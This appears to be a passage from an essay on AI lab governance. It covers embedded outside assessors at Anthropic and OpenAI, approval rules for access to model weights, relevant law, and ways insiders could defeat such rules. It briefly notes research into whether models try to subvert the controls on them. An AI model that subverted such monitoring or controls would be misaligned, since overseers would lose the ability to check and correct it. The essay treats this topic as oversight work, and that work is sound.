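*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had come out two weeks earlier, under older terms that gave METR weaker rights and let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review drew only on a report that Anthropic had written itself, so there was probably less to hide. An outside reviewer with more access may be able to publish a smaller share of what they see.

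OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another of these agreements, for a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's staff and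 executives can't settle. Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't meet that pledge. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

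None of the powers these companies and assessors describe would let an outsider block a change to the access rules. The assessors can look, test, ask questions and publish. They mostly study how models behave and the systems that monitor them, so they may not be watching the approver list at all.

If an assessor notices that the chief executive has replaced two approvers with allies, the assessor can ask for the records, raise the matter with a board committee and describe it in a report. Those steps take days or months, while someone can copy the weights out of the company in minutes. The company also controls the assessor's login. Observation can't block anything, but an executive who expects a public report may decide against the change.

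### Why a company might refuse

Giving an outsider a veto can hold up urgent work. If the outsider can be reached before a request lapses only 70 percent of the time, at most 70 percent of good requests can succeed, however many employees are available. Letting any one of three such outsiders approve raises the limit to 97.3 percent, assuming their availability is independent, but the company then has to trust all three with its plans.

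Outside organizations are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called them near-misses and increased its security spending.

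The damage from a breach depends on the outsider's powers. If every change needs approval from the outsider and two employees, a thief who steals the outsider's key can block changes, or approve one that two employees have approved, but can't make a change alone. The danger is greater if the outsider can also read the weights. An approver doesn't need that right, so the developer shouldn't grant it.

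Pressure may be harder to defend against than theft. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it accepts free use of models, though not cash. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time.

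Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and goes too far in treating the proposal as an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR has published criticism of its own position, including the redactions. The point about ending the arrangement matters most for approvals and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the chief executive can cancel the outsider's contract and then remove the seat, the outsider adds nothing to the command count.

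An outsider who doesn't understand a change may refuse it to be safe, since the company bears the delay and the outsider gets the blame if an approved change goes wrong. Or the outsider may approve everything to keep a good relationship with the company. Companies have a fair complaint about mistaken refusals. A veto over a product release could cost a company a great deal of money and the outsider nothing, though a veto over a dozen changes a year to the approver list would cost the company much less.

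### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules that touch on internal access, but neither prescribes an outside vote.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover internal governance, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

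The law doesn't set a number of approvers. The company writes the framework, so a three-person rule for changing the approver list becomes a legal commitment only if the company includes it. Including it would make it harder for a chief executive to drop the rule quietly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to setting a security goal for their most capable models that covers insider threats, and to assigning responsibility for overseeing severe risks, for instance to a board committee. They also commit to limiting access to these models' unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, and to reviewing that access regularly. A company could do all this and still let one administrator edit the approver list, although that would be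 hard to reconcile with a serious goal of protecting against insiders.

Contracts that give an outsider a seat can be revoked, but a law could solve this by making the seat compulsory. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has given itself until December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Between watching and a veto

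A company that won't accept an outside veto could instead notify an outsider whenever somebody changes a sensitive rule or the approval system. The software would send a numbered record of each change to a server that the outsider controls, so the outsider could tell if a record was missing. Each record could also include a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that the company couldn't later rewrite an old record undetected. The outsider would learn who gained access and who approved it, but wouldn't need to see any research.

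Sending an outsider records of changes to the access rules takes almost no effort and can't delay a repair. But it doesn't stop a fast theft, and someone who controls the software that sends the records could falsify them. The records are much more useful if the contract lets the outsider alert the board committee at once, rather than only mention the problem in the next quarterly report, because the committee may then be able to act the same day.

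A stronger version lets the outsider delay a change to the approval system for up to three days while the board committee reviews it, but not reject it. With 12 such changes a year, the outsider could cause at most 36 days of delay in total. This suits a company that worries about an outsider with a grudge, but it requires a committee that can meet within three days.

The strongest of these options gives the outsider a binding vote on changes to the approval system, but no say over who reads the weights or joins the payroll group. Changes to the approval system determine whether everybody else's vote will count, and they are rare enough for the outsider to review carefully. But this vote does little by itself, because if the existing approvers all obey the chief executive, the chief executive has no need to replace them.

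### One allocation for the weights store

The hypothetical developer therefore needs an approver outside the chief executive's command on every route to the weights, including ordinary access. The simplest way to do this is to change whom the security team answers to. A committee of directors who don't work for the company would appoint the head of security, set that person's pay and have the sole power to dismiss them. The head of security would then choose and manage the security approvers.

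Applied to the four classes of change, the approvals could look like this:

| Decision | Who must approve | People, counting the requester | Approvers the chief executive can't dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-hour read of the weights | The security approver on call | 2 | 1 |
| An everyday change | A teammate or manager | 2 | 0 |
| A change to a sensitive rule | The asset's owner and a security approver | 3 | 1 |
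| A change to the approval system | An infrastructure engineer, a security approver and an outside assessor | 4 | 2 |

Of the three approvers, the asset's owner knows whether the evaluators need an exemption, and the infrastructure engineer knows what an edit to the identity provider will do. The security approver can refuse either of them. Reviewing the timed grants would take the security team about 100 minutes a week.

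Any of three people at the outside assessor can vote, using keys that the developer doesn't manage. If none of them answers within three days, the chair of the board committee can vote instead. Restoring the last approved settings after a lockout doesn't require the assessor's vote. The assessor automatically gets a record of every change to a sensitive rule. Only the committee can end the assessor's contract, and it must give 90 days' notice.

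Under this arrangement, the chief executive can no longer get the weights just by giving orders. The chief executive can order a researcher to request them, but a security approver must still agree, and replacing that approver requires both the head of security and the outsider. The command count is two for reading the weights or changing a sensitive rule. It is three for changing the approval system, because the outside assessor or the committee chair must also agree. These counts assume that nobody controls both the chief executive and the board committee, and that security staff can't request the weights themselves.

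Several people could still defeat it:

- **A researcher and a security approver working together.** They can copy the weights during an ordinary four-hour grant. Assigning requests to approvers at random makes it harder to plan but doesn't prevent it.
- **A chief executive with one ally on the security team.** The chief executive can order a researcher to keep filing requests until the ally is on call.
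- **An owner who controls the board.** The owner can replace the directors, who can replace the head of security, who can put pressure on the approvers. The outsider can refuse changes to the approver list but has no vote on ordinary reads.
- **Whoever controls the cloud's management account.** This person could bypass the scheme unless the developer treats logins to that account as changes to the approval system. The cloud provider's own staff might bypass it even then.

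A government could also defeat this arrangement, because it may be able to give orders to the developer, the assessor and the cloud provider at the same time. No approver in its jurisdiction is fully independent of it. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures against this threat that no single company can adopt. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of frontier projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.
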